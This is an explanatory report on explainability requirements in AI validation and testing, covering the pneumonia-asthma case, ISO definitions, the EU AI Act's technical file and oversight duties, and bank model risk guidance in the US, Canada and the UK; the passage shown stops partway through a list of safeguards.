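# Explainability in AI validation and testing: requirements, methods and records

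## What explaining a model means in validation and testing

Before an organisation uses an AI model, somebody has to decide that it is good enough. Banks do this for models that score loan applicants, and hospitals and device makers do it for models that estimate a patient's risk. Validation is the work of checking, with evidence and some independence from the developers, that a model is fit for its intended use. The validation record is the dated and signed body of test plans, logs, results and conclusions that supports the decision. Laws, supervisors and technical standards increasingly call for that record to cover the reasons for a model's behaviour as well as its error rate. Explainability is the extent to which a given audience can understand those reasons.

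A model's error rate is easier to measure than the patterns behind its predictions. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025, an international specification on testing AI systems, defines a machine learning model as a mathematical construct that produces a prediction from input data. Features are the measurable properties the model takes as input, such as a patient's age or heart rate. Developers fit the model to training data and then score the final version on a test set, a separate group of cases not used in the fitting. A good score means that the model has learned patterns that hold beyond its training data. The score doesn't show what those patterns are, and some of them can be wrong for the job.

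### A good score for the wrong reason

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a project of the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk ones at home. Neural networks, which pass inputs through layers of weighted links, gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

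The project also tried a less accurate method that produced rules people could read. According to one of these rules, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. Asthma actually raises the risk, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that produced the low death rate.

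Testing on held-out records could not reveal this problem. The test cases came from the same body of records as the training cases, so in both, asthma patients had received intensive care and done well, and a model that gave them a low risk was correct. Breaking the score down by subgroup would not have helped, because the predictions for asthma patients would have matched their outcomes. The test measured who died under the care they received, whereas the hospital needed to know who would die if sent home. Better data could have shown this, but collecting it would have meant varying the care of sick patients, which Caruana and colleagues note is usually unethical.

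The project decided against the neural networks because they might have learned errors that nobody knew of. Nobody had seen the asthma pattern inside a network, but the team reasoned that if the rule learner had found it, the networks had certainly found it too. The team could have repaired that known error, for example by retraining a network without the asthma feature. But if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and the team would not have known to correct it. The team used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma was protective, but the error was one visible negative weight, which a person could change by hand.

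Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the pneumonia datasets with a model that was both accurate and readable. The data covered 14,199 patients with 46 features each, and 1,542 of the patients had died. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. The model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions (GA2M), has this form:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

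The constant β₀ sets the baseline risk. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how much one feature raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. To get a prediction, one reads a value off each graph, adds the values to the baseline and converts the total to a probability. A total of 0 corresponds to 50 per cent, and a total of about −2.2 to 10 per cent. The pneumonia model had 56 such terms, 46 for single features and 10 for pairs, few enough for a doctor to read through.

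In the asthma graph, having the disease lowered the predicted risk. This model had the best test score of the five methods compared, with an AUC of 0.858. Logistic regression scored 0.843, random forests 0.846 and boosted trees 0.849. The top model on held-out data therefore contained a dangerous error that the ranking did not reveal.

The model could be repaired in one step, by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not bias the predictions as a whole. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care. Researchers on the 1990s project also had readable models but missed these two effects, so readability helps only if someone who knows the field reads the whole model.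 The heart-rate graph revealed a different problem, which was that the dataset held no patients with a recorded rate between 40 and 120 beats a minute, apparently because whoever compiled it had entered normal rates as 0.

The graphs show how the model uses each feature, but the model relies on correlations, and the curves can change if someone adds or removes features and retrains it. The fact that asthma patients went to intensive care came from outside the model. *Transparent ML*, a set of lecture slides (Caruana, 2017), nevertheless concludes that a model is not safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it, even with data on a million patients and an AUC of 0.95. The pneumonia case is not enough to support that rule. Reading the model exposed one known error and two suspected ones, but the study did not compare reading with other ways of finding errors.

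### Verification, validation and two words that trade places

In TS 42119-2, verification means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation means confirming that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. If a hospital had specified an AUC of at least 0.85 on held-out patients, the GA2M pneumonia model would have passed verification. It would still have failed validation, because the hospital meant to use it to decide whom to send home. "Validation data", despite the name, refers to the cases that developers use to compare candidate models during development, and a good result on those cases does not validate a model for its intended use.

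ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, published in September 2025, defines an AI system as explainable if "a given human audience" can understand why it behaves as it does. An older ISO definition, which TS 42119-2 still uses, does not specify an audience and requires only that a system express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. Under the newer definition, a model can be explainable to a statistician but not to a loan applicant, so a tester has to know which audience the explanation is for.

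Interpretability usually has a narrower meaning in bank supervision: the extent to which a person can understand a model's inner workings. The GA2M is interpretable in this sense, but a neural network with millions of parameters generally is not, even if its owner publishes every one of them. Other bodies use the word differently. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, connect explainability with *why* a model produced an output and interpretability with *how* it got there. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reverses the two in its *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, where explainability concerns the mechanism (the "how") and interpretability concerns what the output means to its user (the "why"). Pérez-Cruz and colleagues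 acknowledge the conflict in a footnote. TS 6254 avoids it by using "explainability" as the umbrella term for both. The NIST wording may change, because the framework is being revised, according to a notice on *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an online excerpt from it.

Different meanings of "interpretable" can cause trouble in contracts and test plans. A supplier who promises an interpretable model may be thinking of plain-language notes on what each score means, while the bank's validator expects a mechanism that a person can trace.

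Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes a model's behaviour in general, and a local explanation accounts for a single output. The 56 graphs of the pneumonia model are a global explanation. Caruana and colleagues built a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and with 3,956 features it was too large to examine term by term. They gave local explanations for three patients instead, showing the six terms that contributed most to each patient's risk. One patient had a predicted readmission probability of 0.93, chiefly because of 40 hospital visits in total and 19 inpatient stays in the past year.

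These explanations come straight from the model's structure. A post hoc explanation comes from analysing a model after training, and is often used when the model is too complex to read. The difference is important to a validator because a GA2M graph is part of the model's calculation, so it accurately shows what the model does with a feature. A post hoc explanation is a separate calculation about the model and can be wrong, so someone has to check its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model computes.

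### Evidence about the model, or part of the product

In the pneumonia work, the explanations were for people deciding whether a model was safe to use. A hospital could also build the graphs into its software and show them to doctors on the ward. The explanation would then be a function of the product, and the hospital would have to test it like any other. ISO and IEC separate these two uses in clause 7.4 of TS 6254, on verification and validation. Clause 7.4.2 is titled "Evaluation of the explainability component", and clause 7.4.3 is titled "Explainability's contribution to evaluation". The clauses on development and deployment have the same division.

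It is easy to run the two together. A draft specification on verification and validation analysis, ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3, has a list of example evaluation methods. One entry includes SHAP, which draws on Shapley values from game theory, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an output. These are tools for examining a model. The next entry includes "explainability testing with users", where the explanation is itself the thing under test. (The draft went back to its committee in October 2025, so it carries less weight than the finished specifications.)

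An explanation used as evidence has to be faithful to the system's inner workings, and it can be long and technical because specialists will read it. When the explanation is a product function, it has to work for the person who receives it. ISO/IEC TS 6254 accepts that an explanation for an end user can put comprehension and control ahead of fidelity. For example, someone refused a loan may find it more useful to hear about a debt they can pay down than about a factor they can't change, even if both counted against them.

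The definitions in TS 6254 allow an even wider gap, because an explanation can be based on either a "rationale" or a "justification". A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision, while a justification identifies grounds that would be sufficient for it, without assuming anything about what the system used. A justification may satisfy a customer, but it provides almost no evidence about the model. For example, one could justify a low risk score for a young pneumonia patient with asthma by pointing to the patient's age, but the asthma error would remain in the model.

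The validation record needs a separate entry for each use. An evidence entry on the asthma term would identify the model version and the explanation method, and describe both the finding that asthma lowers the predicted risk and the clinicians' judgement that this reflects intensive treatment. It would then note what the developers changed and how the model performed afterwards. If the hospital also showed doctors the six leading terms for each patient, the record would need a requirement for that display, test cases with a pass or fail for each, and results from trials with doctors. Both entries are needed because doctors may understand and like the display of an unsound model, and a careful review of the model's terms does not establish that the display picks the right six.

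### Who reads the record

NIST advises tailoring descriptions of an AI system to the user's role, knowledge and skill. People who rely on a validation record want different things from it.

| Reader | Question | What helps to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why does the model go wrong, and what should I change? | Explanations that refer to the model's internals |
| Independent validator | Do the model's reasons make sense for its intended use? | Global explanations, with proof that they are faithful |
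| Auditor | Did the organisation follow its process, and does each conclusion have evidence behind it? | Dated entries that a third party can trace |
| Supervisor | Does the firm understand the model well enough to answer for it? | Global explanations, known limits and the firm's response to them |
| Deployer | How far can I rely on this output, and when should I overrule it? | Local explanations and the results of testing them |
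| Affected person | Why did I get this decision, and what could I change? | A short local explanation in plain words |

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues similarly say that global explanations matter more to developers, validators and regulators, while local ones matter more to individual customers. They also cite guidance from insurance supervisors that auditors and supervisors need fuller technical information than policyholders do. Auditors are often more interested in the process than in the model. Under most of the bank guidelines reviewed in the paper, internal audit is expected only to assess how well the firm follows its model risk rules, while validators who took no part in building the model assess its soundness.

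Deployers tend to ask about a system in general first and about particular outputs later. TS 6254 gives the example of a judge who must decide whether to use an automated bail risk tool, and then wants to know how reliable its score is in a given case. Many deployers would find it hard to answer these questions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

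The affected person will rarely see the record. They are more likely to receive a statement like one that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote, which tells a mortgage applicant that the bank would have approved the application if their average debt had been 15 per cent lower. The applicant cannot check whether that is true of the model, so someone must test it beforehand and record the result.

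## What the EU AI Act requires in the technical file

The EU AI Act makes part of this record a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. Some are stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Others are AI components of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, rather than on the deployer, which uses it. A bank that uses a credit-scoring model is a deployer, and it is also the provider if it built the model itself.

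Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must draw up technical documentation for the authorities that enforce the Act and for notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some systems before sale. Article 11, as amended in July 2026 and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires this file to demonstrate that the system complies with Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

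Annex IV sets the minimum contents of the technical file. The duties to account for a model's behaviour are in points 2(b), 2(e), 2(g) and 3. The European Commission's online copy of the list, *Annex IV*, does not contain the word "explainability", and it requires a provider to "explain" only how the software components fit together.

### Logic, parameters and aids to interpretation

Point 2(b) requires the provider to describe the system's design, including the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". For the pneumonia model, a reader could have spotted the mismatch between the entry on optimisation and the intended purpose without opening the asthma graph.

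The phrase about parameters is harder to apply because the Act does not define the word. In machine learning, parameters are usually the internal numbers that training adjusts, and an inspector would learn nothing from a list of the relevance of each one in a neural network. The phrase makes more sense if "parameters" means the factors that drive the output, such as income or existing debt in a credit model. Training determines how much influence these factors have, so the provider has to find it out afterwards, by reading the model if it is a GA2M or by using a post hoc method if it is a neural network. Point 2(b) does not expressly require proof that the result is faithful to the model.

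The same point covers trade-offs between the technical solutions that a provider adopts to comply with Section 2. A provider that gave up a readable model for a more accurate one has made such a trade-off and should record the decision in the file. An inspector can then ask how much accuracy the provider gained. In the pneumonia study, the readable model scored best, so choosing a less readable one would not have improved accuracy.

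Point 2(e) requires the provider to assess which technical measures deployers need to help them interpret the outputs, and point 3 requires it to describe the measures in place. If the assessment finds that loan officers need to see which factors lowered an applicant's score, but the product displays only the score, the file contains evidence against the provider. Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions for use to describe these measures as well, so the provider has to keep three descriptions consistent.

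### From Article 13 to test evidence

Under point 2(g), the file must include the validation and testing procedures, the main characteristics of the data used, and test logs and reports that the responsible persons have dated and signed. It must also give the metrics for accuracy, robustness and "compliance with other relevant requirements" of Chapter III, Section 2. The need to measure that compliance can be a reason to include explanations in the test reports.

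Article 13 is in Section 2 (European Commission, *Article 13*). Its first paragraph requires providers to make the operation of a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. If this is one of the "other relevant requirements", the file must give the metrics for it. Those metrics have to come from tests, and point 2(g) requires the reports of all tests, so the provider would need a signed and dated report on whether deployers can interpret the outputs.

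The first part of this argument is well supported, because Article 11 requires the file to demonstrate compliance with all of Section 2, which includes Article 13. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), makes the same connection in its guide to transparency.

It is less certain that a provider who must demonstrate compliance must also measure it. Annex IV applies only "as applicable to the relevant AI system", and point 2(g) is limited to "relevant" requirements. Section 2 includes duties that nobody would measure with a number, such as drawing up the file, so "relevant" must exclude some requirements. A provider could argue that it excludes Article 13, and that a description of the user interface and a copy of the instructions are enough. The provider could also argue that the file need only list the metrics it happened to use.

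Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret the system's output, and a description of a screen does not show that they can. The better reading is therefore that test evidence is required. This is an inference from the wording, and no authority has had to enforce this reading because the duties do not yet apply.

Even on this reading, the provider decides what to test. Article 13 sets no threshold for "sufficiently transparent" and adds only that the type and degree of transparency must be "appropriate". Neither Article 13 nor Annex IV names a method, so a provider may use SHAP, a readable model, counterfactuals or something else. The instructions for use must describe, "where applicable", the system's capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output, so the provider of a system without such capabilities may have nothing to describe.

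The verb "interpret" can also be read in more than one way. A loan officer can interpret a score by knowing what it stands for, for instance that about 20 in 100 applicants with this score default, and that the score is unreliable for people with short credit histories. This is close to what NIST means by interpretability. A provider can supply this information without explaining why the model gave the score, so a model that nobody can explain does not automatically breach Article 13. Whether deployers can use its output appropriately without the reasons depends on the job. A doctor, for example, needs the reasons in order to notice that a low risk score rests on a patient's asthma.

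### Oversight and explanations to affected people

Article 14, also in Section 2, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly with the tools available, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

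The word "correctly" makes Article 14 easier to test than Article 13. A provider can show trained overseers a set of outputs, including some wrong ones, and count how often they understand the output and how often they overrule it when they should. Point 2(g) covers Article 14 for the same reason it covers Article 13, so the provider should run such a trial before sale and keep the results. The deployer needs the results too. According to VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, a deployer's tasks under the Act include putting the oversight measures into practice and suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise, which its staff can't do unless they can tell a malfunction from an ordinary output.

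Article 86 gives a person affected by a deployer's decision the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the AI system played and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure, and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

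This right concerns the decision, which can rest on more than the model's output. If a loan officer weighed a score against other documents, the main elements of the decision include the officer's own reasons. If the officer simply followed the score, an explanation that omits the factors behind the score would explain almost nothing. A deployer therefore has to record, when it takes the decision, the version of the system it used, the input, the output and what the human did with the output. Article 86 places the duty to explain on the deployer, but the explanation tool has to come from the provider, so the deployer should arrange for the tool before buying the system.

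The Act obliges deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but Article 86 sets no time limit for requesting an explanation. A deployer that deletes its logs after six months may be unable to answer a later request.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's creditworthiness insufficient. The case arose under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that the person can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles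 "actually applied" to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty. The Court added that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result, a form of counterfactual explanation.

The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful to what the system did. A justification in the sense of ISO/IEC TS 6254 would not satisfy the Court, because it need not reflect what the system used. A statement that a lower debt would have changed the result must be true of the model that made the decision. To check this a year later, the company needs that version of the model, or a way to rerun it, and the person's data as they stood on the day of the decision. Testing the method that generates these statements before using it on customers also helps.

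The Court also ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The company therefore needs records that an outsider can examine, even if the customer never sees them.

The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person takes part, but it applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right. The ruling binds companies now, whatever the Act's timetable. Article 2 of the Act, as amended, leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from exceptions unrelated to explanations.

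### The timetable and the missing standards

Providers of stand-alone high-risk systems originally had until 2 August 2026 to comply. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline, and postponed it. A summary by a Spanish law firm, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), gives the new dates:

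| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems embedded in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

For some embedded systems, product-safety law may replace parts of the Act's own requirements. Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, which has been postponed, so in practice it will probably take effect on the first of the two dates, even though the article itself was not postponed.

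A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model of system before the relevant date can keep selling that type without meeting the new duties, unless its design changes significantly. To rely on this exemption, the provider needs records of the design as it stood on that date. A provider that retrains its system every few months could find it hard to say when the design has changed significantly.

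The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) give late standards as one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested, reviewed and cited in the EU's Official Journal. Citation gives the standard a presumption of conformity, so a provider that follows it counts as complying with the requirements it covers unless someone shows otherwise, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) then announced exceptional measures to finish the standards by the end of 2026.

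By October 2026 they had finished one. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a standard for quality management systems, so it concerns how a provider organises its work. The standard for explanations is prEN 18229, where "pr" marks a draft. Logging, transparency and human oversight were originally the subject of a single part, and AESIA still cites it under that title. As late as March 2026 the Serbian standards institute's project page, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), listed Part 3 as covering both transparency and oversight. There are now three separate parts:

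- **Part 1, logging.** The draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and the catalogue entry for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version placed on the market. Logs of that kind would also help a company answer a request like the one in the Dun & Bradstreet case.
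- **Part 2, transparency.** This part is the closest to Article 13. Its scope, in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers terminology, requirements and guidance for transparency in any sector, and names no explanation method. VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) still described it as a draft in November 2026.
- **Part 3, human oversight.** The German public comment period ended on 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's page on the draft. The table of contents that DIN published has clauses on helping overseers interpret outputs, on testing for automation bias and on technical documentation. The testing clause fits the view that oversight calls for test evidence, although drafts can change.

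CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard on 12 July 2026, and the Official Journal cited it on 14 October, about three months later, according to Digital Policy Alert. At that pace, even if Part 1 comes out on its catalogue date, it would be cited around the end of August 2027, only three months before the first duties apply. The Commission had proposed making the start of the duties depend on whether standards were available, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, so the duties will begin even if the standards are not ready.

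Annex IV, point 7 requires a provider without a harmonised standard to describe in detail the solutions it adopted to meet Section 2 and to list any other standards it applied. For Article 13, the provider must describe its own method of making outputs interpretable, and it will have no official benchmark to compare that method with.

### Interim advice from Spain

AESIA's guide is one of the more detailed attempts to fill the gap. It dates from 10 December 2025, came out of a Spanish pilot scheme for testing AI under supervision, and is not binding. It uses two examples throughout: a system that decides on financial aid for families at risk of social exclusion, and a smart insulin pump.

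The guide advises providers to choose the simplest model that meets the objectives. For both examples, it picks decision trees and linear regression and rules out neural networks, arguing that the extra accuracy might not matter, but it gives no figures to support this. The argument is plausible for the aid system, where the outcome is hard to predict anyway, but much less so for a pump, where a small dose error can harm the patient. A provider that followed the advice would still need its own comparison of models to support the trade-off entry under point 2(b).

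AESIA also recommends explanations at three levels: the system's overall reasoning, its decisions on groups of similar cases, and each individual decision. At the group level, officials can check whether families of similar size and income received similar decisions. This would catch inconsistent treatment, but it would have missed the asthma error, because that model consistently gave asthma patients lower risk scores.

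Another recommendation addresses that problem more directly. It says the deployer should record which correlations it considers valid and which it does not want, and the provider should document how the system handles correlations. If a hospital had stated beforehand that asthma must not lower a patient's predicted risk, its validator would have had a specific correlation to check for.

The guide recommends giving people affected by a decision counterfactual explanations in plain language. A family that the system turns down should learn what would have qualified it for the aid, for example including a dependent relative it had left out of its application. The Court of Justice said that a similar kind of explanation could be sufficient. AESIA also warns that an explanation given to one family member could reveal another's finances.

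The guide ends with a list of 32 documents that can help build the technical file. It assigns 13 to the provider, 13 to the deployer and four to both, and leaves two unassigned. Nine of the provider's 13 are manuals, including separate ones for the tools that explain the whole system, groups of cases and single decisions. The deployer's documents include the reports on final tests of the data, the model, the quality of the results and performance before the system goes into operation, although Annex IV makes test reports part of the provider's file. None of the 32 documents reports whether the explanations are accurate or whether deployers understand them. A provider that produced all its assigned documents could show that its explanation tools exist and how to operate them, but would still have to design and run the tests for Articles 13 and 14 itself.

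## What banking, medical device and aviation rules require

Banks, medical device makers and aircraft manufacturers also have their own regulators, who were reviewing models and software long before the EU AI Act. Many of these regulators' rules don't mention explainability, so a firm often has to work out what it must explain from provisions on understanding, validating and using a model. Some of those provisions are much more binding than others.

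### The new US guidance for banks

The main US guidance on bank models was SR 11-7, a supervisory letter from April 2011, until the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the new guidance as more closely tailored to each bank's size and risk. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

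The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides validation into three parts. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened, and ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as conditions change. The third part, conceptual soundness, covers whether the model's design, assumptions and data choices make sense for its purpose, which explanations can help assess. Evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, but for others the agencies consider different assessments more practical, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models".

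That phrase is the guidance's only mention of interpretability. It addresses the difficulty that a machine-learning credit model often has no theory to evaluate. An economist can ask whether a formula for default risk is based on sensible assumptions, but a model built from hundreds of decision trees has no such formula, so a validator has to examine what it learned. The guidance does not specify which measures to use, how accurate they must be or what result would count against the model.

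Benchmarking can expose a model that behaves oddly for its data, but finding a fault in the data itself requires someone to look at what the model does with each feature. In the pneumonia study, the rule learner, the logistic regression and the GA2M all learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, so a validator who benchmarked one against another would have found that they agreed.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the new guidance, also rescinded two more specific documents, a 2021 OCC handbook and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the handbook told examiners to assess whether a bank's model ratings took explainability into account. It also required banks to determine whether the level of explainability suited the model's use when its conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate. US banks that want a standard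 for sufficient explainability now have to write their own.

The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Under a footnote, the agencies may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore can't object merely because a validation file contains no interpretability measures. If the bank has lent heavily based on a model that nobody there understands, the examiner may have a case, but it would rest on the unsafe practice rather than the guidance.

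### Generative models in US banks

Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 as "novel and rapidly evolving". Generative models produce text or other content, and agentic systems take actions, such as starting a payment. The line may be awkward to draw in practice. Suppose a language model reads an applicant's bank statements and rates the stability of their income, and a conventional model then uses that rating to score the loan. The guidance covers only the scoring model, although an error in the language model's rating would affect the score. The agencies leave banks to choose controls for excluded tools through their own governance.

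In April the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including these systems. The OCC has since acted alone for the banks it supervises. Its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (4 November 2026) issued a framework for its examiners. The OCC took the term "super intelligence" from a September 2026 executive order and uses it for the technologies that US law had called artificial intelligence.

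In its framework, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the consequences of its failure, how much agency the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, with less weight on technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), factors that could feed into the classification include explainability, whether a decision can be reversed and how sensitive the data are.

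The framework creates no expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster points out, but it indicates what examiners may ask about. A bank that uses a language model in lending would be prudent to record how far it can explain the model's outputs and what it does when it can't explain them.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada has taken almost the opposite course. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises the country's federally regulated banks and insurers, and OSFI's *Guideline E-23* will apply to all of them from 1 May 2027. It defines a model broadly enough to include AI of any kind, and explainability comes up at five points in a model's life:

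- **Rationale.** When proposing an advanced model, its owner should consider how much explainability the use requires, and whether a "black box" needs alternative controls.
- **Data.** Data should be accurate, representative and traceable, partly because these properties make the model and its outputs easier to explain.
- **Development.** The institution should set explainability requirements. These can vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy, the applicable regulation and the effect on customers.
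- **Review.** Reviewers independent of the developers evaluate whether the level of explainability suits the intended use.
- **Deployment.** The institution reviews the requirements again and communicates "explanatory outputs" to the people who need them.

If the owner and developers decide what level of explanation is necessary before the review, the reviewer has a requirement to test against. Under SR 26-2, a validator may have to choose the measure and judge the result without a prior requirement. OSFI still lets the institution decide what to require, so a bank could set an undemanding requirement and meet it. The reviewer's job includes challenging the model's risk rating and purpose, which gives some protection against this.

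E-23 also lists the minimum information an institution must keep in its inventory for each model that carries more than negligible risk, including approved uses, limitations, the reviewer and the date of the last review. The list has no entry for explainability, so an institution that wants to find every model with a weak explanation has to add a field or record the weakness as a limitation.

Banks and insurers asked OSFI, Canada's financial supervisor, for leniency on models they buy from others. In the letter published with *Guideline E-23*, OSFI declined to make an exception for third-party black boxes or for vendors unwilling to share documentation. It also refused a grace period for validating vendors' updates after deployment, although an institution's exceptions policy may allow limited use before validation is complete. When asked about generative AI, OSFI replied that its outcomes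 and principles do not vary with the algorithm, so a Canadian bank cannot exempt a language model from its model risk rules for being new.

The UK's approach contains less about explanation. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out five principles in its supervisory statement *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect on 17 May 2024. They cover model identification, governance, development, independent validation and the measures a bank takes when a model underperforms. The principles apply whatever the technology, but only to firms with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements.

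The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) includes explainability in a model's risk rating. Risk is higher for complex models that are "difficult to understand or explain in non-technical terms", and where it is hard to anticipate the output from the input. A validator can test both, for instance by asking credit officers to predict how the model will score a set of applications.

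The British definition of a model is also broader than the American one. It includes models with qualitative outputs, whereas SR 26-2 covers only methods that produce quantitative estimates, so a language model that writes credit assessments could fall within the UK principles. UK firms should also consider applying the principles to complex rule-based systems that materially affect business decisions. SR 26-2 excludes rule-based processes that are not based on statistical, economic or financial theory.

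SS1/23 sets supervisory expectations. Firms assess themselves against it at least once a year, prepare plans to fix any shortcomings and report to their boards. In April 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority (2026) clarified that the expectations are not conditions for approval of an internal model. In the same month it widened their use through *LIAF01/26* (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2026), under which firms with internal model approval also assess their stress-test models against SS1/23.

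### Why opaque models attract stricter rules

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States in September 2025. They used the 2023 draft of E-23 and the 2011 US guidance, so their account of Canada and the United States is out of date, but their reasoning still applies. They found that only a couple of the guidelines mentioned explainability, but most implied a duty to provide it. A board cannot challenge a model it doesn't understand, developers cannot document a model's logic without knowing it, and validators need some account of that logic to judge conceptual soundness. Under the US guidance, business staff were also supposed to question a model's assumptions when its outputs made no sense.

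These duties become heavier as a model becomes harder to explain. The guidelines tell firms to rate each model's risk, with more complex models rated higher, and to apply more frequent and intensive controls to the riskier ones. An opaque model in an important use is therefore subject to the strictest requirements, including the implied duties to understand it, which the authors call somewhat ironic. The result is still defensible, because a bank has more to find out about a model it can't read, and a rule that relaxed as models became more opaque would reward developers for choosing opaque ones.

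The difficulty is whether a bank can comply. The authors identify five limitations of current explanation techniques:

1. An explanation may not represent how the model actually reached its decision.
2. A small change in the input can produce a very different explanation.
3. An explanation that holds for some cases may fail for a wider population.
4. There is no generally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete.
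5. A misleading explanation can look plausible.

The fourth makes the others harder to deal with, because a validator who suspects an explanation is wrong may have no agreed answer to compare it with. The experiments behind this list and the tests a validator can still run are described later.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Dutch regulators on a requirement that the results of internal credit-risk models used for capital be "plausible and intuitive". This is hard to apply to AI models, because a counterintuitive result may be a better estimate than a traditional model's, or the model may have learned a misleading pattern in the data, like the asthma rule. Rejecting every counterintuitive result would exclude some good models, but a validator who accepts them all because the test score is high is not assessing conceptual soundness.

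The authors' answer is to permit limited waivers. A supervisor would first ask the bank to justify a complex model against simpler challengers, in a variety of scenarios with substantially different inputs. If the complex model performed "unambiguously and significantly better", the bank could use it without fully meeting the explainability standard, provided that the shortfall was small and the supervisor had considered how risky the use was. The safeguards would include:

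- frequent tests of whether outputs are stable and repeatable, some of them by third parties;
- continuous monitoring, with stronger data governance and human oversight;
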